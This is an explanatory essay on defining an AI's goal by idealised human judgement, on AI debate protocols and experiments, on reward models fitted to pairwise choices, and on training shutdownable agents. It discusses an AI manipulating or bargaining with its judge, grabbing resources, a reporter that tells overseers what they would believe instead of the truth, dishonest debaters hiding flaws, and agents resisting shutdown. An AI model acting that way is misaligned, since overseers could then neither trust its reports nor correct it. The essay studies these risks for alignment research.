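If the person starts a program that never stops, the definition produces no number. Christiano could cut off any program after a million years of running time, but he wants the person to be able to run longer ones eventually, and there is no general way to tell which of those will stop. One reader suggested giving the simulated computer a device that correctly determines whether a program will stop. The definition would still be exact, but no program could compute the number it defines, even with unlimited time.

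Christiano offers his definition as the first precise goal he knows of that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He doesn't think it solves the problem of controlling AI. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* (2012), a short post that introduced the idea to other researchers, he adds that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that an exact definition lets people state their objections exactly.

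Christiano's *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, suggests a variant that suits the comparison of plans better. It defines the utility of an action directly, as how good he would judge the action to be after idealised reflection. He first defines the utility of a world in this way, but to rank actions by that definition, someone still has to decide what "the world that results from this action" means and how likely each world is. When the idealised judge evaluates actions directly, it can settle the questions of decision theory too. The judge needs to understand the consequences of each action only as well as the AI does, because a consequence that the AI can't anticipate can't guide its choice.

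### Other ways to define the ideal

Later proposals change who does the judging:

- Christiano's 2021 version uses real people in futures that the AI might bring about, each of whom can pass the decision to someone they trust more.
- June Ku's version uses the values that a program attributes to people after analysing the causal structure of their brains.
- Tamsin Leake's version, QACI, uses the answers that one person would have given on a real occasion if the question had been different.

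The 2021 version comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. A person today chooses which of their possible near-future selves or successors should decide for them. The one they choose then chooses someone a little further in the future, and the chain continues until it reaches people wise enough to evaluate what the AI did. They all live in the real world under the AI's protection, so none has to think inside an imaginary computer.

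Ku has written her definition as code for an infinitely powerful computer. Its input is a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. For each brain, the code looks for the simplest and most coherent set of beliefs and preferences that explains how the brain would respond to every possible input. It then considers how the person's values might develop, giving more weight to developments that better satisfy the person's own standards for making decisions. The only part Ku knows to be uncomputable is the length of the shortest program that produces given data, which she says a finite approximation could replace. She had automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones.

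QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Someone receives a question and records an answer some time later. The AI's goal refers to the answer this person would have recorded if given a different question. One answer can supply the next question, so a short period of real thought can stand in for a very long one. Leake and Persson write this out as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, using probability distributions over possible states of the world.

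Ku's version partly answers a complaint about Christiano's. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* says that Christiano explains how to hand the problem to simulated people but not how anyone's values should develop. It proposes finding the decision procedure that human brains follow, idealising it by its own standards and giving the result to the AI. That requires a theory of idealisation now, and if the theory is wrong, the definition is wrong too. A participant in the discussion of Ku's *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* preferred Christiano's version because it assumes less about what morality is.

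### Can an AI reason about so remote a definition?

Christiano expects the AI to have logical uncertainty about the number the process would produce and to act on its best guess, without running the process. He points out that people can already predict some of the process's conclusions. For instance, they are confident that the simulated person would disapprove of torturing people. If the AI can reason in any way that people can, it will reach the same conclusion and avoid torture.

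In the discussion of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a critic responded with a variation on the definition that replaces the brain scans with a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that is easy to compute from the scans but practically impossible to reverse. The definition now starts with a brute-force search for the scans that match the code, so it describes the same person and produces the same number. People still know that the number will be lower if the AI tortures someone, because they know whose brain was scanned. But an AI that has only the definition can't break the code, so it learns nothing about the person. The critic concludes that the AI's reasoning may fail even where ours succeeds.

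Christiano replied that the AI could notice that people are good at predicting one another, and then use their methods or ask them. The critic doubted that the AI could do this without a usable model of a person, or that it would know what to ask, since nobody has a formal definition of torture. The first doubt has weakened since 2012, because language models can predict much of what people approve of without brain scans. The AI would still have to work out that a long mathematical expression about scans and computers describes such a person.

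Until it does, its behaviour could be dangerous. If the only way to learn about the number is to compute it, an AI might take over as many resources as it can to do so. Another participant was less worried, arguing that an AI able to see why it should take control of our world could probably also see why it should not destroy it.

The 2021 definition is meant to avoid the problem by relying only on questions that a capable AI should find easy, such as what people will do and what will happen next. An AI that can gain power must already be good at predicting both. But a chain of choices may lead to people in a future that the AI considers very improbable, and an AI can gain power without being able to predict such futures.

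This definition also depends on honest answers. The main example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the cameras will show. Its designers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter might learn to translate what the AI knows, or it might learn to give the answer that a person watching the cameras would believe. Both give the same answer in every case that people can check, so training may not distinguish them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* contains no full solution, but it suggests training many reporters in different ways as a precaution and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering.

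### Can the AI influence its judge?

The AI is supposed to raise the number by making the world better, but it might also do so by influencing how the simulated person chooses the number. Suppose the person simulates the AI to find out how it would act under different definitions of utility. The AI could then in effect bargain with the person by behaving well only if they adopt a definition that is easy to satisfy.

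One reply is that the AI has no such influence as long as the people inside the process take no input from it and don't simulate it. They would have to avoid simulating other dangerous AIs anyway. But Christiano wants them to eventually watch the AI's reasoning and choose the number based on it. The isolation is therefore a precaution for the early stages, and it works only if the people know when they understand enough to drop it.

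Isolation is impossible if the judges are real people who live alongside the AI. Christiano suggested one safeguard before the 2021 report. People would score each hour by how much of what they value was kept as they changed over that hour. People at the end of the process would score the final outcome, and the AI's utility would be the product of all these scores. If ordinary life loses 0.001% an hour, about 92% remains after a year. If the AI kills someone and puts a robot accomplice in their place, the score for that hour is zero, and so is the product, whatever the later scores are.

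Christiano expected problems with multiplying scores in this way. The safeguard also works only if whoever scores each hour can detect everything the AI did in that hour.

### Does the reflection converge?

The idealised person has to create an environment from nothing, and critics worry that small early decisions could change everything that follows. Someone with an unlimited computer might simulate attractive company and put off the problem forever. They might also realise that they are in a hypothetical situation, which Christiano admits would change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter. If human values are largely selfish, the simulated people might eventually tell the AI to serve them instead of the people outside.

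A defender can plausibly argue that different courses of reflection may all lead to good enough results when the choice is between curing a disease and spreading it. The argument is less plausible when the choice is between two plans that reasonable people already disagree about. In the discussion of Ku's talk, the same participant suggested that people's basic norms leave their moral views very under-determined, and that much depends on their surroundings and on what earns them status. Some people may want to fix their present views so that further reflection can't change them.

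The definition still ranks the two plans under any one set-up, provided the process ends, but there may be no justification for choosing that set-up over another. Suppose researchers define 100 set-ups that seem equally reasonable, with different people, instructions and rooms. If plan A gets the higher number in all 100, the choice among them does not affect the ranking. If A gets the higher number in 60 and B does in 40, the researchers could treat the plans as unranked, just as philosophers use a set of utility functions to represent incomplete preferences. They could instead go with the majority, but then the ranking depends on which 100 set-ups they chose.

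### Debate before a judge with ten minutes

A real person may have only ten minutes to compare two plans, whereas an ideal judge would hear every argument for each plan, every reply, and every reply to those replies. With ten possible statements at each turn and six turns per exchange, there are a million possible exchanges.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called *debate*. Two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the more truthful and useful information, and training rewards the winner. Each system has a reason to make the statement its opponent will find hardest to answer. The judge hears only one of the possible exchanges, but if both systems play as well as possible, hearing the others would not change the verdict.

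In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person did not have to think of the passport problem or its solution, but can judge whether the reply answers the objection. Irving and colleagues hope that, in most debates, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

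A longer argument shows how much checking this can save. Suppose two delivery plans serve the same 1,024 addresses. A file lists the cost of serving each address under each plan, but the judge has time to look up only one address. System 1 correctly claims that plan A costs 200 dollars less in total than plan B. System 2 claims that A costs 100 dollars more.

The judge asks system 2 to divide its claim into two halves. System 2 answers that A costs 60 dollars more over the first 512 addresses and 40 dollars more over the rest, since the two figures have to add up to 100. In fact, A costs 60 dollars more over the first half and 260 dollars less over the second. System 1 challenges the second figure, and system 2 has to divide that figure too. A false total has at least one false part, so system 1 can challenge a false figure every time. After ten divisions, the dispute is about one address.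 The judge looks up the costs for that address and finds that system 2 is wrong. With a million addresses, 20 divisions would be enough.

If the judge divides system 1's claim instead, the system can give true figures every time, and the last one will match the file.

The judge must be reliable about every address, including the ones that rarely come up. If the judge would misread the costs at just one address, a random check would hit that address once in 1,024 times. But system 2 chooses how to divide its false total, so if it can predict the mistake, it can put the whole error there and win.

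### What the 2018 theorem proves

Irving, Christiano and Amodei compare debate with simpler ways of getting help by the complexity class each can handle. A judge working alone with little time can answer questions in P. If one adviser supplies short proofs, the judge can also confirm yes answers to questions in NP. They prove that debate between two optimal players lets the same judge answer any question in PSPACE.

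In chess, for example, the question might be whether White can force a win within 50 moves. With about 30 choices at each turn, there are around 10^148 lines of play, too many for the judge or an adviser to go through. In a debate, the system that answers yes plays White and the other plays Black, and the judge only has to check the moves and the final position. An optimal White player will win whatever Black does if a forced win exists, and otherwise an optimal Black player will prevent it. The proof of the theorem uses the same method on logical formulas, with one system choosing the values of some variables and the other trying to make the formula false.

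The theorem assumes that:

- the judge follows a fast procedure and applies it without mistakes;
- both systems play optimally, however much computation that takes;
- the debate is short, meaning that its length grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.

Comparing two loop-free plans and evaluating a single plan with loops are both in PSPACE, so debate could in principle settle either question. The theorem that debate can settle PSPACE questions does not extend to Christiano's idealised person, whose computer has unlimited memory.

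Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When two systems that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Every pixel the systems revealed was real, so they could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal.

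### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Optimal play is a strong assumption. In 2020, after running trial debates between people, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a strategy they called an *obfuscated argument*, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is.

For example, let N be the product of two 100-digit primes. A quick test can show that N is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest system could claim that N is prime because no number between 2 and 10^100 divides it, and then split this range in half as often as the judge asks. The honest system knows that one half must contain a factor, but not which half. To reach the factor, it would have to guess correctly about 332 times in a row, with a chance of about 1 in 10^100.

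In this case, the honest system can show the judge the quick test instead. The problem is more serious when it has no such alternative, for example if it has learned from millions of cases that a plan will fail but can't explain exactly why. It can tell the judge that its opponent's argument contains a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest system could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge could not tell which claim was true.

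This is consistent with the 2018 theorem, because an optimal player would know the factors. But real systems have limited computing power, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the honest system will win.

### Protocols that limit the honest system's work

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras dealt with part of this problem in 2023 with *doubly-efficient debate*, which is efficient for both the judge and the honest system. They assume that a known procedure would answer the question in T steps, some of which may ask for a human judgement. One system writes out the steps, and the other can point to a step that it says is wrong. An honest opponent can find any wrong step by carrying out the same procedure, and if every step is right, there is no error to find.

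They prove that the honest system needs only slightly more computation than T, roughly T log T, even if its opponent can use exponentially more. The number of human judgements the judge needs does not grow with T. They extend the result to procedures with random steps and to human judgements that vary between occasions, provided that small changes in the probabilities of those judgements cannot change the final answer much.

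This makes some kinds of idealised judgement feasible to approximate. Suppose the criterion is the verdict a committee would reach by following fixed rules and making a million small human judgements. If two AI systems can predict those judgements accurately, the judge can check the result by making only a few of them. But the honest system still has to work through the whole procedure, and no system can do that if T is the number of steps Christiano's simulated civilisation would take. The method also requires a procedure that someone can write down, which excludes conclusions an AI reaches by pattern recognition and can't break into steps.

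In 2025, the same three researchers proposed *prover-estimator debate*, which addresses obfuscated arguments more directly. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives a probability for each and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks one claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

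Suppose a dishonest prover divides the range of possible factors into 1,000 parts, one of which contains a factor. For each part, the estimator gives a probability of 0.999 that it contains none. If the prover picks a part at random and says the estimate is too low, the estimate will be too low by 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and too high by 0.999 in the other, so the prover gains nothing on average. It could do better only if it knew where the factor was. The estimates also imply that the whole range contains about one factor, which contradicts the prover's conclusion that it contains none.

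Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as its opponent. The main one is that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. The argument about factors is not stable, because changing each estimate from 0.999 to 1 changes the expected number of factors from one to zero. An honest prover therefore could not use it to show that a number is prime.

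Many comparisons are more stable than this. If plan A is cheaper than plan B at 700 addresses out of 1,000, changing each estimate by 0.001 changes the expected total by only one address. But if each plan depends on a long chain of events, any of which could ruin it, a small error about each event can reverse their ranking.

### Experiments with weaker judges

None of these theorems shows how well an ordinary person or a small language model judges a debate. In the first tests, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) asked people difficult questions about a text they didn't have time to read in full, and gave them arguments for and against the possible answers. The arguments did not make people's answers more accurate, even when the debaters could respond to each other.

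Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) let people debate for longer about stories that the debaters could quote but the judge had not read. For comparison, some judges talked to a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of question and checked automatically that their quotations were genuine. They tested people and weaker language models as judges, and compared them with judges who had neither the story nor any arguments.

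| Experiment | Judge | Compared with | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | One adviser | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker language models | No help | 48% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | No help | 60% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive. This matters for training by debate, which rewards persuasion rather than truth. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael (2024) trained language models to win debates against copies of themselves. Judges were about four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters. When they trained a single adviser to be persuasive, the judges did not become more accurate.

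In all these experiments, the debaters had read something that the judge had not, so debate may help mainly by bringing the right passage to the judge's attention. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested this by adding questions in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was weaker at reasoning. On every task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for a randomly chosen answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge lacked the text, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

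The second kind of task is more relevant to idealised judgement, because the idealised person differs from the real judge mainly in having more time and computing power to think. A method that only passes on missing facts would not make up for that difference. The language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger debaters might be better at explaining mathematics or at hiding mistakes.

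Two 2025 studies looked at harder conditions. Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people, many of whom already had strong opinions, to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate between two AI systems made them 10% more accurate overall than advice from one. The improvement was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often weaker AI systems could successfully oversee stronger ones in several games. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale, a lead that gives a player an expected score of about 10 out of 11, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game and less than 14% of the time in three others.

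The researchers could measure accuracy because they already had an answer to each question, but nobody has one for two plans whose ranking depends on what people would think after long reflection. A test closer to this case would compare the verdicts that judges reach after a ten-minute debate with those of similar people who have studied the same two plans for a month.

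## What do choices between pairs reveal about an ordering?

The judges in the debate experiments each chose between answers to a question. AI developers collect millions of such choices and use them to estimate which answers people prefer. Nobody has to state what makes an answer good, and a model fitted to the choices can compare answers that no person has seen. But the method assumes that the choices follow from one set of scores, and sometimes they don't follow from any.

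### From choices to scores

Most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every option has a score, r, and the probability that someone chooses A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

When options A and B have equal scores, people choose each half the time. They choose A 73% of the time if its score is 1 higher than B's, and 88% of the time if it is 2 higher.

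A reward model is a neural network that takes a request and an answer and outputs a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have chosen between, adjusting the network to make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the network assigned to the answer the person chose. A prediction of 73% for that answer gives a penalty of 0.31, and a prediction of 27% gives 1.31. If people chose A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the average penalty is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(73/27), or about 1. Developers then train a language model to write answers that get high scores.

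Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so scores of 5 and 4 fit the choices exactly as well as 105 and 104. Since people compare answers to the same request, their choices do not determine whether a good recipe should score higher than a good travel tip. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

The size of a difference in scores measures how reliably people choose one option over another, not how much better that option is. Suppose 99% of customers choose a delivery for $10.00 over an identical one for $10.05. The difference in scores is ln 99, or about 4.6. If only 60% of patients choose the better of two operations, because the leaflets are hard to follow, the difference is about 0.4, even if the better operation adds years of life. Someone who averaged these scores to get the expected utility of a plan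 would give more weight to saving five cents than to getting the better operation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used preferences between lotteries to derive utilities that can be averaged, and ordinary comparisons don't provide that information.

### Choices that go in a circle

Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time. To predict the first two results, the model must score A above B and B above C. It therefore scores A above C and gets the last pair wrong.

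The best fit gives all three options the same score. When scores minimise the penalty, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 70 times against B and 30 times against C, for a total of 100 wins in 200 comparisons. B and C also win 100 each, and equal scores predict 100 wins for every option. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if people had chosen by coin toss, even though one option in each pair won 70% of the time.

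*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition for a perfect fit. The log odds of each percentage are the score difference that would predict it. Scores can reproduce all the percentages if and only if these log odds add up to zero around every cycle. Here the log odds are ln(70/30), or 0.85, for each pair, and add up to 2.54.

The result also depends on which pairs the developers collect. If they never ask about C and A, the model fits the other two results perfectly, with gaps of 0.85 each. It then predicts that people will choose A over C 84% of the time, when only 30% do.

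A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person has a consistent ranking. Suppose one person ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a single score can match the majority on every pair if and only if there is no such cycle. Pooling different people's rankings cannot fully explain the 70% example, though. A ranking can include at most two of these three preferences, so if everyone answers from a fixed ranking, the three percentages add up to at most 200. In the example they add up to 210. If each person always gives the same answer to the same pair, at least one person in ten must make cyclic choices.

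One way to avoid the problem is to give up scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) instead train models that take two answers and predict how often people will choose each, so the models can represent a cycle. A prediction that people prefer A to B is enough for someone choosing between those two plans. But if all three options are available, none is best. The Nash approach then looks for a mixture that no option beats on average. Here the mixture picks each option a third of the time, and any single option wins against it exactly half the time.

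The absence of cycles doesn't show that the scores measure what people value. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that choices made from habit, such as favouring short answers or familiar formats, can fit the formula perfectly. A strong enough habit will lead people to consistently choose an answer they would judge worse if they paid attention to its content, and the reward model will learn that order.

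### Pooling people with different values

Developers usually combine choices from many people without telling the reward model who made which choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the model, including the person's identity, their mood, and the instructions they were following.

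They prove that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to such data ranks options by *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is its average win rate against the options it could face. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally likely pairs, and a model that can give any option any score.

A Borda count can reverse the majority's choice between two options because of a third. Suppose three people out of five rank the options A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

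| Option | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 140 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 40 |

A beats each of the others head to head, but B has the highest total. Voting theorists call an option like A a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to select it as one of the known faults that reward models inherit from the Borda count. The best-fitting scores predict that about 58% of people will choose B over A, but only 40% do. Without C in the training data, the fit would have ranked A first. So the estimate for two plans can depend on which other plans the data included.

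People can also get a better result for themselves by lying about their preferences. If the three people who favour A claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 80, C's rises to 100, and A wins with 120.

A correct prediction of what most people choose may still be a poor guide to what is best for them overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose including the information lowers each well-off student's utility by 1, because it wastes their time, and raises each poorer student's by 20. If 80% of the students are well off, including it raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But 80% of the choices go against it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave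 it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a choice doesn't show how much the person cares. The fitted scores still give that order if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every option, and independently across options. The grant doesn't meet that condition because it matters far more to some students than to others. Weighting choices by how much people care would help the poorer students, but it would also give more influence to anyone with extreme preferences.

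Developers can at least look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They used a dataset in which people had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without giving the models the criterion used for each pair. They then tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. One version of their method did so in 13% of cases when they judged each answer by the low end of its range. It predicted which of two harmless answers people found more helpful with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

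### How accurate are current reward models?

What choices between pairs reveal about an ordering depends on what counts as the right answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can recognise an answer that is correct, safe or on topic, usually by picking it out of four. The best of over 100 models scored 84.1%. It belongs to a family that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced, whose training data came from a collection of 40 million pairs.

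Other benchmarks come closer to measuring preference. *DualEval* (2026) checks predictions against the answers people chose, excluding ties. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a model identifies the style of answer a request calls for. For example, a short formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants the precise legal meaning, while a long casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs two good answers, only one of which meets a particular user's needs.

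| Benchmark | What makes an answer right | Best result | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Mostly correctness and safety | 84.1% | 25% on most questions |
| *DualEval* | A person chose it | 71.5% to 87.5%, by subject | 50% |
| Zhou and Li, two answers | It suits the request's style | 70.0% | 50% |
| Zhou and Li, four answers | It suits the request's style | 49.3% | 25% |
| Ma and colleagues | It meets one user's needs | 75.9% | 50% |

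The *DualEval* results in the table come from a proprietary reward model. A public reward model predicted only 57.3% of people's choices on coding and 70.8% on mathematics, though the samples were small, with 120 to 376 pairs in each subject.

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on the standard used to judge the answers. The model that led Malik and colleagues' benchmark usually picked the one good answer out of four there. With only two answers to choose from, it was right 68% of the time on Zhou and Li's benchmark and 67% to 72% of the time on Ma and colleagues'. Most of the reward models in Ma and colleagues' tests were not given the user's profile, so they had no information about what that user needed. They may have beaten chance because personal needs partly overlap with general quality. Zhou and Li's requests do contain the necessary information, so missing information is less likely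 to explain the errors on their benchmark.

A model can order two answers correctly and still have an accuracy below 100%. If 70% of people prefer one answer, a model that always predicts the majority's choice will correctly predict 70% of individual choices. Someone comparing two particular plans would therefore benefit from knowing how often people disagree about similar pairs, which the averages in the table don't show.

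### Do language models have an ordering of their own?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes pick "A" regardless of what it stands for.

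They then fitted a relative of the Bradley-Terry formula. In this *Thurstonian* model, the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

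Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle, compared with 25% if choices were made by coin toss. Larger models also gave a lottery a value closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many options, but the fitted utilities still often failed to predict the models' answers.

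Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o's values implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model may deny this preference if asked directly. These figures come from curves fitted to many choices, so they depend on the assumption that the choices reflect one underlying scale.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) question that assumption. A utility function can fit a fixed set of choices without predicting how the chooser will treat new cases. So the researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made better and worse versions of each. After checks, they had 100 "ladders" of seven steps, from worst to best.

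They compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model with a consistent ordering should choose a better step at least as often as a worse one when each is paired with the same statement. For instance, if it chooses step 4 over a statement half the time, it should choose step 5 over that statement at least half the time. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step series passed this test on average. The pass rate was highest for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, at 80.1%, and was 10.1% for a base model with no further training.

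When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models' choices matched the intended order 97% of the time. The inconsistency appeared when each step was compared with a third option. A model might rank step 5 above step 4 but still choose step 4 over the third option more often than it chose step 5.

The test is strict because a single reversal in a series counts as a failure. If each of the six moves up a ladder had an independent 8% chance of a reversal, only 61% of series would pass. The average result is therefore compatible with fairly rare reversals, and Ajayi and colleagues found that the choices mostly followed the ladders. They also acknowledge that models may not be able to distinguish some neighbouring steps. But the test is also lenient, because a model whose choices don't depend on the steps would pass. Opus 4.6's choices changed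 little from step to step, which may partly explain its high score.

Mazeika and colleagues found more coherence in larger models, but Ajayi and colleagues found no steady rise with size. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models without reasoning, the smallest passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Letting them reason raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. But with reasoning, GLM-4.5's pass rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

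The two sets of results can both be right. Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list usually differ a lot in value, so small inconsistencies rarely produce a cycle. Neighbouring steps of a ladder are close in value, so small inconsistencies can produce one more easily. A fitted utility function may therefore predict a model's choice between a kayak and an asteroid impact very well but be unreliable for two similar plans.

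### Are preferences the right thing to estimate?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a reward model would be the wrong target even if it predicted every choice perfectly. They call the usual approach *preferentist*. It assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should therefore aim to match people's preferences.

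They reject all three assumptions. A preference for one plan over another leaves out the reasons for it, such as the other plan being unfair or breaking a promise, and people need those reasons to judge new cases. Some values may not be comparable on any single scale. Rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable, since a cruel person's preferences can satisfy all its conditions.

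Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate. For example, a student may prefer that a tutoring program write her essay, and a reward model trained on her choices would learn to score that highly. A standard for tutors could require the program to help her write it herself.

A defender of preferences can reply that the student may also have a preference about this. If she wants to learn, her choice of the finished essay is a poor estimate of what she prefers overall, and the remedy is a better estimate. Christiano's idealised judge is an attempt to define such a preference. The reply works less well if she has no wish to learn and the standard protects someone else, such as a future employer who relies on her degree. One could count the employer's preferences too, but then someone has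 to decide how to weigh them against hers, and the preferences alone don't determine the weights.

The argument that values are incomparable counts against giving every option a single score, but people can still have preferences that leave some pairs unranked. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents the Bradley-Terry formula as useful because it gives developers something simple to minimise, and does not defend it as a theory of human values.

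A standard also needs a way to rank plans when its requirements conflict. Suppose a standard requires the tutor to be honest and to keep students motivated, and a student with a weak draft asks whether it is any good. If the people who wrote the standard did not foresee this, the tutor has to judge which reply they would think better, and one natural way to find out is to ask them to compare replies. Their comparisons would be evidence of what the standard requires instead of what the student would like. The developers would then be asking different people a different question, but the fitted scores would still have all the faults of pooled choices.

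### Starting from a condition on preferences

Developers can also start by deciding what structure an agent's preferences should have, then train the agent to have it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley does this for agents that people need to be able to shut down.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. The theorem assumes, among other things, that an agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that the agent plans by working backwards from the end. Such an agent will prevent its own shutdown if it prefers what it could achieve by staying on, and will cause its own shutdown if it prefers the result of shutting down. Decision theorists dispute several of the assumptions, so the theorem doesn't show that every capable agent must behave this way.

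Thornley's solution is to drop completeness. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes that agents have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. If shutdown comes at noon either way, a POST agent prefers making 5 dollars to making 3. But it has no preference between either of these trajectories and any trajectory that ends at midnight.

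Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If an agent were indifferent between making 3 dollars by noon and 6 dollars by midnight, adding a dollar to the midnight option would make it prefer that option, which would give it a reason to delay its shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST would still have no preference. Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies POST and some further conditions maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. It will therefore not spend resources to make an early shutdown less likely if doing so would leave it with less no matter when the shutdown came.

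*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman, Ziakas and colleagues, 2025) trained simple agents towards this condition. The agents collected coins on small grids and could choose between shorter and longer trajectories. An ordinary reward for coins would teach an agent to pick whichever length offered more. The researchers instead based the reward on how many coins the agent collected relative to the most it could have collected at that length, and lowered the reward for lengths it had already chosen in the same series of rounds.

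A simplified version shows why this leads to random choice. Suppose there are two trajectory lengths and two rounds, each round gives a reward of 1 if the agent collects every coin it can, and repeating a length halves the second reward. An agent that always picks the long trajectory gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If it cannot remember its earlier choice, it does best by choosing at random each time. It then repeats a length half the time, so its average reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.75. It also has a reason to collect as many coins as possible whichever length it picks.

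The trained agents collected coins effectively at each length and chose between lengths at random. This is early evidence, because moving around a grid is much simpler than the work people would give a capable agent.

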